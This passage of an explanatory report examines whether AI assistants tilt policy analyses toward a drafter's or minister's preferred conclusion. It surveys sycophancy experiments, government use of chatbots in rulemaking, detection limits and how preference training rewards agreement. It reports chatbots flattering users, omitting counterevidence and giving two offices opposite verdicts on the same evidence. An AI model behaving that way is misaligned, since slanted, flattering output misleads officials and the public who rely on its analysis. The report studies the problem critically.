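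In a separate experiment, Abboud and colleagues tested whether the models favoured the user's country by beginning some requests with "I'm a law student from" followed by the name of the aggressor or the target. They calculated the share of answers that moved towards the user's country minus the share that moved away. The difference was between 0.03 and 0.12 for every model, but was statistically significant only for Qwen3.5-397B, for which 21% of answers moved towards the user's country and 9% moved away.

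Nationality may be a poor guide to what a user wants, since a law student from the aggressor's country may not want to defend its army. Fu and colleagues used political descriptions, which were much more informative, and the answers shifted more. An official whose minister has publicly promised to scrap a rule also gives the assistant a clearer cue than nationality does, so the small effect in this experiment offers limited reassurance about policy drafting.

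An assistant's fixed leaning and its tendency to follow the user can vary separately. When Fu and colleagues assigned political personas to five models, the choice of persona explained 11–25% of the variation in the positions the answers took. But having a persona explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far a user's opinion or identity moved the answers. A department that corrects its assistant's political leaning may therefore leave its tendency to follow the user unchanged.

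### Separating tilt, leaning and incompleteness

A department can measure all three with one checklist and a paired-prompt test. Suppose experts list twenty equally strong findings about the filter rule, ten favourable and ten unfavourable. The assistant summarises the evidence once for a minister who supports the rule and once for a minister who opposes it.

| Minister's position | Favourable findings included | Unfavourable findings included | Difference |
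|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the rule | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | +4 |
| Opposes the rule | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 |

The average difference is +2, so the assistant leans towards the rule whichever minister is asking. The tilt is 2, the amount by which each minister's position moves the difference from that average. The two summaries together leave out 12 of a possible 40 findings, or 30%. If the department had tested only the minister who opposes the rule, the assistant would have looked balanced, because its lean towards the rule and its tilt towards the minister's position cancelled out. A real test would need many repetitions.

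Assessing the leaning, unlike the tilt, requires deciding what a balanced summary would contain, and experts may disagree about that. For example, a difference of +2 might be justified if the favourable findings came from better studies.

An incomplete summary can also help one side, even when the drafter's wishes don't affect what the assistant writes. Suppose an assistant always drops a study's limitations, including some of the methods and context that Wu and colleagues found missing from policy briefs. An official who wants a proposed rule gives it a favourable study, and an official who opposes the rule gives it an unfavourable one. Each gets a summary that sounds more certain than the study. A paired-prompt test on either study would show no bias toward the drafter's view, but a checklist that included the study's limitations would show that they were missing.

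## Experiments on whether people notice and what it does to them

A biased draft does less harm if the drafter notices the bias and corrects it. The bias is hard to notice because studies an assistant chose to fit the drafter's belief can look just like studies that happen to support it.

### How sound reasoning can lead to false certainty

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain the problem with a model of a user who makes no mistakes in reasoning. The user follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. The process has four steps:

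1. The user sees some initial evidence and works out how probable each possible explanation is.
2. The user settles on one explanation, usually a probable one, and tells the chatbot.
3. The chatbot supplies an example. An unbiased chatbot draws it from the world as it is, while a sycophantic one draws it from the world as it would be if the user were right.
4. The user assumes that the example came from the real world, updates by Bayes' rule, and returns to step 2.

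With an unbiased chatbot, the user's beliefs approach the truth. With a sycophantic one, write p(h) for the user's belief in explanation h and p(d) for the chance of receiving example d. The average belief after one example is

Σ p(h | d) × p(d) = p(h),

where the sum runs over all possible examples. A group of such users is therefore, on average, exactly where it started. But each individual grows more certain.

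Suppose that 100 officials each think there is a 60% chance that factory filters reduce hospital admissions. A study finds a reduction 80% of the time if the filters work and 30% of the time if they don't. Sixty officials tell the assistant that the filters work, forty say that they don't, and the assistant picks studies to match. One favourable study raises an official's belief from 60% to 80%, and one unfavourable study lowers it to 30%. Sixty officials can expect a favourable study and forty an unfavourable one, so the average belief stays at 60%. After many rounds, about sixty officials are almost certain that the filters work and about forty that they don't, whatever the truth is. With unbiased studies, nearly all of them would have reached the right answer.

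These officials are wrong only about how the assistant chose the studies, so knowing about sycophancy should help. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), simulated users who knew that a chatbot might be sycophantic became convinced of something false much less often than those who didn't, though some still did. Their risk fell when the chatbot was sycophantic most of the time, because its answers then followed their messages closely enough for them to detect the sycophancy. An assistant that only occasionally favors the drafter's conclusion may be harder to detect.

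### A guessing game with 557 people

Batista and Griffiths tested their model with a game in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, which also fits narrower guesses such as "even numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied the second and third sequences, which were supposed to follow the rule.

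| What the chatbot showed | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Sequences chosen to break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Sequences chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Whatever it produced without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth group, the chatbot had orders to praise participants' thinking but none about which sequences to show, and 11.8% found the rule.

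People who saw random sequences were five times as likely to find the rule as people with the ordinary chatbot. The researchers had not planned that comparison, but the difference is too large to be explained by chance. The planned comparison, between sequences that fitted the guess and sequences that broke it, showed a clear difference in confidence, but the difference in how many people found the rule could have been chance.

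The experiment shows what confirming examples do to people more clearly than it shows why the ordinary chatbot supplied them. The chatbot may not have been responding to people's guesses. After 2-4-6, the obvious next example is 8-10-12, and a chatbot that showed this to everyone would have misled most of them in the same way. The researchers also note that the task was abstract and the stakes were low. But the participants went wrong without seeing a single false example, and an official could do the same after reading only accurate studies.

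### One-sided advice compared with no advice

Every participant in the guessing game used a chatbot, so the results cannot show whether people would have done better alone. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports an experiment that included decisions made without AI. Its 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30. One decision was how strongly to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes.

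The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, but the conversations still moved people away from their leanings. The gap between people with opposite leanings shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of its size among people who decided alone. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would grow. On questions with a right answer, people who used the chatbot made slightly smaller errors.

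The likely reason is that even a one-sided adviser mentions some points people have overlooked. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more supportive, the share of its arguments favouring the participant's leaning rose from 62% to 77%, and the benefit disappeared. That share predicted the effect on decisions better than flattery did, so a department should worry more about missing counterevidence than compliments.

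These results are compatible with those of the guessing game, because a one-sided adviser can be better than none and worse than a balanced one. A one-sided assistant may help an official who would otherwise have written from memory but hurt one who would have read the literature. The participants were also deciding for themselves. When an official drafts for a minister, the minister faces the consequences of a missing argument and never sees the conversation with the assistant.

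### Trust in a chatbot that agrees

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied more personal advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They found that eleven AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did. When members of an online forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

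The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who received endorsement felt more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. They were also 10–28% less willing to apologise or make amends. They rated the endorsing replies as better, trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again. These preferences matter because developers train models partly on user approval.

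Telling people that the reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its influence on them. Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair". The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, much as a policy draft might leave out the people a rule would burden.

These experiments concern personal conflicts rather than policy analysis. An official has less self-image at stake in an estimate of hospital admissions than in a quarrel with a friend, so the effect on conviction could be much smaller in policy work. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore show the difference between endorsement and criticism, but not the effect of endorsement alone. Political questions are closer to policy work. *Sycophantic AI increases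 attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's political views more extreme and more certain, while ordinary models had no such effect.

### Noticing may require a comparison

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, created four versions of one chatbot and had 200 people discuss policy questions with them, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers. The version instructed to put accuracy first ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, and the most sycophantic version 9%.

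The participants rated the ordinary and the most sycophantic versions about equally for respect, satisfaction and trust. They rated the accuracy-first version lower, including 3.7 out of 5 for trust against 4.3 for the ordinary one. The researchers did not vary tone separately, so that version may have scored lower just because it sounded colder. The four versions changed people's opinions about equally often, but people lost confidence in their opinion in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 4% with the ordinary one. A drafter who prefers the more agreeable assistant may therefore be choosing the one less likely to raise doubts.

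By contrast, participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable. This may be because they talked to both versions, while each of Naveed and Fain's participants used only one. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, supports this explanation. Users who spotted sycophancy often did so by asking different chatbots the same question or by looking for inconsistent answers. Staff are less likely to make such comparisons if their department gives them a single assistant and one answer at a time.

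In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticize sycophancy research for neglecting human perception. They argue that the word "sycophancy" implies an attempt to win approval, yet researchers usually measure it with fixed prompts or an LLM judge. Only one of the works they reviewed used human raters, and those raters assessed the model's general performance. Batzner and colleagues suggest calling the pattern "agreeableness bias" unless someone has measured how people perceive it.

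The newer experiments have begun to fill that gap, and they also show why the problem can't be defined by what drafters perceive. A slanted analysis is still slanted when the drafter calls it objective, and it is probably more dangerous. Paired-prompt tests can show whether an assistant tilts, but measuring how often the tilt survives into the final document requires experiments with people.

### When the assistant changes the drafter's mind

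The assistant can also influence the drafter. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shift among 2,582 people writing about subjects such as the death penalty and standardised testing. Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

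The researchers in these experiments gave the assistant a bias, so the results are not evidence that assistants tilt towards the drafter's preferred conclusion. But an assistant could pick up a preference from the user's prompt and then influence the user. Suppose an analyst with no view on the filter rule tells the assistant that the minister wants it. If the assistant then favours the rule, the analyst may come to support it and later defend the draft sincerely.

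People also often leave AI text unchanged. For *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers asked people to edit AI-written paragraphs on British political issues until the text reflected their own opinion. People edited only 23% of the paragraphs, and most of those edits were small. Some paragraphs may have needed no changes, so this is weak evidence that people missed errors. But it suggests that much of an assistant's wording would stay in the final draft.

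Participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026) felt in control of their texts, though several admitted that suggestions could take the content in a direction they had not intended. One participant whose views differed from the assistant's found its suggestions "rather annoying", while those whose views matched came to trust it more. Drafters may therefore notice an assistant's slant sooner when it conflicts with their views than when it matches them.

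### Whether professionals under review would do better

Most of these participants were members of the public recruited online. Officials know their subject, answer for what they write and have colleagues who check it, so they may be more alert.

However, expertise alone does not prevent biased reading. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, a study that did not involve AI, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. They showed staff a small table of results in which comparing raw numbers, the obvious approach, gives the wrong answer and only comparing proportions gives the right one. The share who read the table correctly was 65% when it was about a skin cream and 45% when the same numbers were about the minimum wage. Staff made more mistakes when the result went against their views on inequality. Economists were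 more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell about as much as anyone else's when the table was about the minimum wage.

Dutch civil servants did better in a different test, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022). The researchers gave 1,345 of them a prediction that conflicted with other evidence, and they were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. Nor did they follow advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes, as members of the public had in an earlier study by the same researchers. The researchers suggest that officials had become wary after a recent scandal, in which Dutch tax authorities relied on an algorithm that used nationality to help decide which childcare benefit claims to treat as suspect. If they are right, officials can learn to watch for a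 particular danger, but those who have learned to check an assistant's references for invented studies may still not look for studies it left out.

What users know could also change the advice they get. In the theoretical model in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), better-informed users receive less tilted advice, and political distortion matters most when what people want differs from what they believe.

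Review adds some protection. When Banuri and colleagues had 81 economists answer alone and then again in pairs, accuracy rose by 12%, though some of the gain may have come from seeing the question twice. The problem had a right answer that one partner could demonstrate to the other, and discussion would help less with an omission that neither recognised. Doctoral-level reviewers, who saw only one specification from each of the opposed immigration analyses, passed most of them. Banuri and colleagues also say that policy professionals are often good at finding sympathetic reviewers and at hiding doubtful assumptions in footnotes. A reviewer who also wants the rule to pass may miss the same gap as the drafter.

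None of these experiments tested whether officials notice when an AI draft leans towards their minister's position. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva, 2026), a registered trial that runs until January 2028, will come closer. It will give an AI tool for searching and summarising evidence to thirty Sri Lankan officials who draft or review policy documents, and compare them with thirty who do not get it. With so few participants, the trial can detect only large effects. Its main measures are the officials' attitudes and self-reported use of evidence, but the researchers will also code the evidence in policy documents. If they record which side each cited study supports, they could see whether the tool's users cite more evidence of all kinds or only more of the evidence that suits them.

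## How governments use these assistants and what can be observed

Researchers cannot observe an assistant's tilt toward the drafter's preferred conclusion as directly in government as in an experiment, because officials do not draft the same analysis twice for ministers who want opposite conclusions. Researchers must rely on public records, leaks and court cases. These sources show that several governments use AI to draft policy, but they seldom reveal which documents officials drafted with it or what they asked for.

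### Drafting and repealing rules in the United States

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with its own version of Google's Gemini. The report drew on internal records and interviews with six staff. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, later told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and that a rule should go from idea to a full draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. One staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

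The reported plan does not mention cost-benefit analysis. But the White House office that reviews significant rules also reviews this analysis, so the department's economists would have to finish it within the same 30 days.

Other agencies use AI at other steps. The lawyer Jordan Ascher writes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) that the Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use generative AI to judge whether each public comment supports, opposes or is neutral on a proposed rule, according to a Bloomberg article excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

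Public comments are one way for an agency to receive counterevidence that it did not look for, and a tool that sorts them can lose that evidence. If a hospital association sends new admissions data on the filter rule and the tool records only that the association supports the rule, the agency counts the comment but loses the data. Ascher warns that checking an AI summary of thousands of comments may take as much work as reading them. He suggests that agencies run the tool on comments from past rules and compare the results with their own earlier summaries.

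The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk formerly headed, has made the largest claims. In slides that leaked in 2025, it credited an AI tool with decisions on 1,083 sections of housing regulation in under two weeks, and with writing "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A former regulation writer at the bureau, who discusses the slides in Open Banker's *AI for Federal Rulemaking*, was startled by DOGE's estimate that repealing a section without the tool takes only 36 hours of staff time. The slides promoted the tool, so they are weak evidence of what it did. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes unrestricted AI in rulemaking, says it is unclear whether DOGE ever used SweetREX, a deregulation tool that a DOGE associate pitched to the housing department. The housing department has not commented.

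### Why outsiders cannot tell which rules to examine

Congress requires federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. The 2025 inventories include 445 uses that agencies consider "high-impact", according to Government Executive (2026), a news site for federal managers. The inventories describe tools and purposes, so they are little help in finding out how an agency wrote a particular rule. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also lets an agency report some widely used applications once, however many offices use them. A drafting assistant could therefore appear as a single entry whether it had edited one paragraph or written fifty rules. The Defense Department is exempt from some of the requirements, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress.

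Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, explains the legal consequence in a forthcoming article, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). Agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rules, and readers often cannot recognise AI text, so anyone who wants to challenge a rule because an agency misused AI must first find out that it used AI. Courts also apply a presumption of regularity, which means they assume officials did their work properly unless evidence shows otherwise. Dooling thinks this was tolerable while agencies could be assumed to control the writing of their own rules. Contractors had already weakened that assumption, as Dooling and Potter described in *Regulatory Body Shops*, and Dooling argues that AI destroys it.

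People can challenge an analysis without knowing who wrote it. If an analysis of the filter rule leaves out lost working days, a trade union can object to the omission whether a person or a model made it. The secrecy is a greater obstacle for researchers. To find out whether assistants cause such omissions, they would need to compare analyses written with AI to those written without it, and they cannot tell which are which.

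Interested groups can try asking agencies about their use of AI. Ascher's organisation, Governing for Impact, did this in a comment on a proposed civil service rule. It asked whether the agency had used AI, which product, with what prompts, what the product had produced and how staff had checked it. Ascher writes in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* that the law on rulemaking already requires agencies to disclose the main data and assumptions behind a rule and explain any computer model they use, though he concedes that this duty may not cover every use of AI.

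The prompts are the most important item on that list for detecting tilt. Ascher wants officials who review a draft to see the prompts too, and says that careful prompting cannot remove the risk that staff under pressure will "consciously or unconsciously cue an LLM to reach preferred conclusions". Another commentator, Thevenard, recommends that agencies publish their prompts and methods when they use AI to process comments, according to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026).

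### What may happen in court

Former federal officials told Bloomberg that courts may overturn actions in which agencies used AI. US law requires an agency to reason from the evidence to its decision, and a judge may be unable to establish how a model reached its output. Lauren McFerran, who heads a technology institute at the AFL-CIO union federation, made the same point at a panel covered in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which welcomes AI as a way to find outdated rules, also warns in *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* that a court could strike down a rule over even a small error, because agencies usually have to defend the reasoning they published.

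These warnings are mostly about mistakes and unexplained reasoning. An analysis biased toward the drafter's preferred conclusion might contain neither, and a judge might still find a rational link between its evidence and the decision.

One case exposed what officials had asked a chatbot. In 2025 two DOGE staff members gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because the event affected Black civil rights. The government then cancelled more than 1,400 grants. In May 2026 a federal court ruled the cancellations unconstitutional. The government had argued that the exchange with ChatGPT merely provided context, but the court held that the chatbot's classifications were the government's own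 (Ascher, 2026, *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*).

The words "at all" in the prompt encouraged a yes answer, but nobody knows how many grants a neutral question would have flagged, so we can't tell from this case how much the wording tilted the results. The case suggests that an agency could not avoid responsibility for a tilted analysis by blaming the assistant. The prompt became known because people who had lost grants sued. Someone reading a published rule has no comparable sign that a chatbot was involved.

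### Britain, Germany and Switzerland

The British government publishes more about its tools. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a study by the German and Swiss advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, describes Redbox, an assistant that summarised documents for officials and could format information as a note for the Cabinet. In summer 2025 it had more than 6,000 users, who sent 30,000 messages a week. By October the government was closing it down, partly because many departments could use Microsoft's Copilot for free. The Cabinet Office is moving to Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice has arranged ChatGPT accounts for 2,500 civil servants.

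Britain has disclosed much less about what officials ask. The magazine *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, through a freedom of information request. The prompts were seven simple questions, including one about why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious".

German Chancellor Friedrich Merz has said he tried an AI tool on a pension bill and was astonished by what it offered, including specific wording. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often spends one or two hours a day using chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his official prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. Both statements can be true only if structuring a minister's thoughts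 does not count as official use, and a disclosure rule with that exception would miss much of the use that matters. Swiss media have repeatedly mentioned the government's GovGPT assistant, but AlgorithmWatch did not find it on official websites.

Some official guidance may accidentally encourage tilted answers. AlgorithmWatch found guides that advise officials to give the chatbot context, such as which minister a briefing is for. The group tested the effect of such context with an invented request in which a policy analyst asks a chatbot to answer emails from two German politicians' offices. The centre-left office worries about weak regulation of AI, and the centre-right office about the burden on business. Both want to be "evidence-based" and ask which position the evidence supports. The chatbot told the first office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and the second that it favoured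 caution, with "medium confidence" each time.

The task is closer to a ministerial briefing than most of the experiments are, and at least one verdict was wrong or overconfident. But the emails differed in both the politician's name and the worries they expressed, and the chatbot was instructed to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. AlgorithmWatch presents the exchange as an illustration and reports that similar changes had no such effect in other cases.

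In South Africa, researchers at Stellenbosch University have proposed five principles for policymakers: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. In *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) say officials should remain able to do the work without the model, check its output against original sources, name a person responsible for each decision, correct for groups and ideas the model under-represents, and state where and how they used it. They say disclosure should be fuller when the model contributes to a policy's substance than when it corrects grammar.

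The principles would prevent many errors, but they barely address the drafter's preference. For example, checking a summary against its sources does not reveal what the summary left out. A statement that the department "used an assistant to summarise the evidence" would not help readers much either, unless it included the drafter's request to the assistant.

### The tariff claim

The best-known allegation about chatbots and policy is that US officials took the formula for the tariffs announced in April 2025 from a chatbot. Observers worked out a formula that reproduced many of the rates, and found that several chatbots suggested the same one when asked how to fix trade deficits, though the chatbots reportedly warned that it was simplistic and risky. The allegation remains unproven, and AlgorithmWatch, which repeats it, calls it "admittedly unprovable". The formula was simple enough for officials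 to have devised it themselves. Even if an official did take it from a chatbot, that would show reliance on AI, not that the chatbot tilted its answer toward the official's preferred conclusion, because nobody knows what the official asked or whether someone who opposed tariffs would have received a different answer.

### Agencies that tilt without AI

Farber (2019) described an example from before agencies had chatbots. When the first Trump administration analyzed a rule limiting mercury pollution, it disregarded the health benefits of the rule's reductions in fine particles, which are linked to heart and lung disease. This made the rule look unjustified, which Farber thought was "likely the desired outcome all along". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2020), in *On Neglecting Regulatory Benefits*, called insufficient attention to the benefits of regulation a pervasive problem.

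Critics find similar faults in the analyses of 2026. In *Phantom Deregulatory Savings*, Farber (2026) calls the Environmental Protection Agency's claim of huge savings from repealing its rules "a house of cards". SEJ's *Trump Admin Used Bad Logic To Justify Killing Auto Emission Rules* (2026) reports that economists writing in *Science* found errors in how the administration had treated fuel savings, technology prices and mileage when it scrapped vehicle emission standards. Correcting the errors would wipe out the claimed economic benefits. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, estimates that repealing the standards for cars and power plants gives up about $780 billion in benefits from cleaner air, on top of the lost climate benefits.

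The administration's preferred outcome was public. Its 2026 regulatory plan targets 702 rules and projects $1.5 trillion in savings (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations*). An economist working under such a plan knows what the department hopes to find, whether or not they use an assistant.

This history makes any effect of AI hard to isolate. Suppose an assistant drafted a 2026 analysis that ignored health benefits. The drafter might have told the assistant to ignore them, or the assistant might have responded to a hint or copied the omission from an older, human-written analysis in the same folder. The published text would be identical in all three cases.

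### Matching the official justification

Scoring AI drafts against real government documents is also difficult, because the documents may be one-sided themselves. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models descriptions of what 15 Romanian bills would change. They asked each model to write the most likely official justification for each bill five times, which produced 450 texts. An LLM judge then rated each text from 1 to 5 against the memorandum that had accompanied the bill.

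Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged about 4.6 for overall closeness, while three of Meta's Llama models averaged between 3.8 and 4.0. All of them did best on bills that followed a familiar template, such as those carrying out European Union directives, and worst on politically unusual ones, such as a bill to earmark money for one religious institution, for which they invented plausible reasons. Claude Haiku often identified the right kind of argument but cited the wrong article numbers or dates.

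The scores are probably too high. The judge never gave less than 3, and it tended to score longer texts higher. The memoranda were also on public websites, so the models' training data may include some of them.

Lucau and Voicu treat the memoranda as ground truth, but a memorandum is the case that a bill's supporters chose to make. A high score therefore means that a model can reconstruct that case, not that the case is sound. Lucau and Voicu conclude that legislators should worry more about a model's ignorance of local context than about a fixed ideological leaning. The experiment supports the concern about ignorance, but it provides little evidence about leaning because it did not compare matched left-wing and right-wing bills. It also did not test for tilt, since every request asked for a justification. It does show that a drafter can get a convincing favourable case without revealing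 any preference, because the bill supplies enough information.

### Better justifications or better decisions

The economist James Broughel (2026) argues in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that if models can write convincing official justifications from so little, agencies may produce more of them. He was replying to an essay by Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University. Caputo had argued that AI could improve how agencies gather information, reason and remember, and could open their reasoning to scrutiny. Broughel answers that the reasoning an agency publishes may not be the reasoning it used. He expects better-looking justifications for much the same decisions, because AI increases what officials can produce but doesn't change their incentives.

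He also expects agencies to receive worse information. A detailed technical comment used to be expensive to write, which suggested that its sender had something at stake and knew the subject. Once AI can write one for anybody, agencies may give all such comments less weight, and people who know the subject will have less reason to contribute.

Caputo accepts much of this in a note published with the reply. He agrees that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reform is probably necessary. But he thinks advanced AI could itself supply incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to check agencies' decisions.

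How well those outsiders can check an agency's analysis depends on what they are allowed to see. If the agency published its data and code, a critic's AI could rerun the analysis of the filter rule in all 96 specifications and report how many support the agency's conclusion. If the agency published only the finished text, the critic would be like the reviewers in the immigration experiment, who saw only one specification from each agent. Agencies do not even disclose which rules AI helped write, so for now Broughel's prediction looks the more likely one. It could hold even if the assistant had no tilt, because officials could still relabel advocacy as analysis.

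Writing a justification themselves may also restrain officials. An essay in Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, suggests that officials who have to write out the defence of a settled decision sometimes notice that it is weak and change their minds. Officials who start from an AI draft may never notice the weakness. The argument is plausible, but the essay does not measure the effect.

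### Counting sycophancy in real conversations

AI companies have access to conversations that outside researchers do not. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, or about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. It used software to identify roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated classifier then rated these for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly.

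It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back and 9% when the user did not. Pushback may have caused the difference, but people may also push back more in the kinds of conversation where Claude is already more sycophantic. Another Claude model graded the conversations, and staff checked only a small subset of its grades by hand.

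The study left out requests for objective information or for opinions in general terms, which would exclude most policy work. No comparable count for policy drafting appears to be public, and the same method would be less reliable for it. A classifier can recognise a model that gives in to an objection because the whole exchange is in the transcript, but the transcript doesn't show which relevant studies a draft left out.

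### How large an effect a department could detect

A department could estimate an assistant's effect on its own analyses by introducing it in some offices a year before others. Suppose the share of analyses favouring the minister's announced position rose from 70% to 80% in the offices with the assistant, and from 70% to 74% in the rest. Difference-in-differences, the method from the hospital merger experiment, would attribute six percentage points of the increase to the assistant.

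Those six points could still have an innocent explanation if the assistant helped officials find sound evidence for policies that deserved support. To rule that out, a researcher would need to know what evidence was available for each analysis and what the drafter had asked for.

The department would also need about 1,700 analyses from each group of offices in each year, or nearly 7,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point effect. Few departments write close to that many. This kind of observation could reveal a very large effect, and leaks or lawsuits can expose individual prompts, but a moderate tilt could go undetected in a department's published analyses for years.

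## Where tilt comes from in training and trials of reducing it

A department would struggle to detect a moderate tilt in its own documents, so it matters whether developers can build assistants that tilt less. Several teams have reduced sycophancy in trials with multiple-choice questions, forced choices and short political texts, but none of these trials used impact analyses.

### How training can reward agreement

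A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Developers call the result a base model and turn it into an assistant through further training, or post-training. One common method has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kinds of answer people picked.
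3. The assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model usually treats a difference in scores as a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Suppose that people pick the answer that agrees with the user 55% of the time when the two are otherwise equally good. The reward model then learns to add about 0.2 to the score for agreement. In the third step, a setting called β controls how strongly training holds the assistant to its earlier behaviour. The theoretical optimum multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by e^(0.2/β). If β is 0.1, an assistant that used to agree half the time would agree 88% of the time. Real training stops short of the optimum, but a slight preference among people can still become a strong habit in the assistant.

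*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) gave early evidence of a preference for answers that agree with the user. All five assistants tested showed sycophancy, and reward models sometimes scored an answer that agreed with the user above a correct one.

### How much people's choices favour agreement

Newer evidence suggests the preference is weak and uneven. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues published an analysis of three collections of human choices: HH-RLHF (from paid workers), Chatbot Arena (users of a public website), and Community Alignment (people in five countries). An LLM judge rated how much each answer agreed with the user.

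| Collection | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But for invalid claims about moral and personal matters, it was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. What a model learns may therefore depend on whose choices the developer collects.

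A model can learn to agree with wrong claims even from examples in which agreeing was correct. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained a model on arithmetic problems in which the user gave the right answer and the model confirmed it. The trained model also confirmed wrong answers. An assistant that learned mainly from well-informed users could similarly learn to agree with an official without checking the claim.

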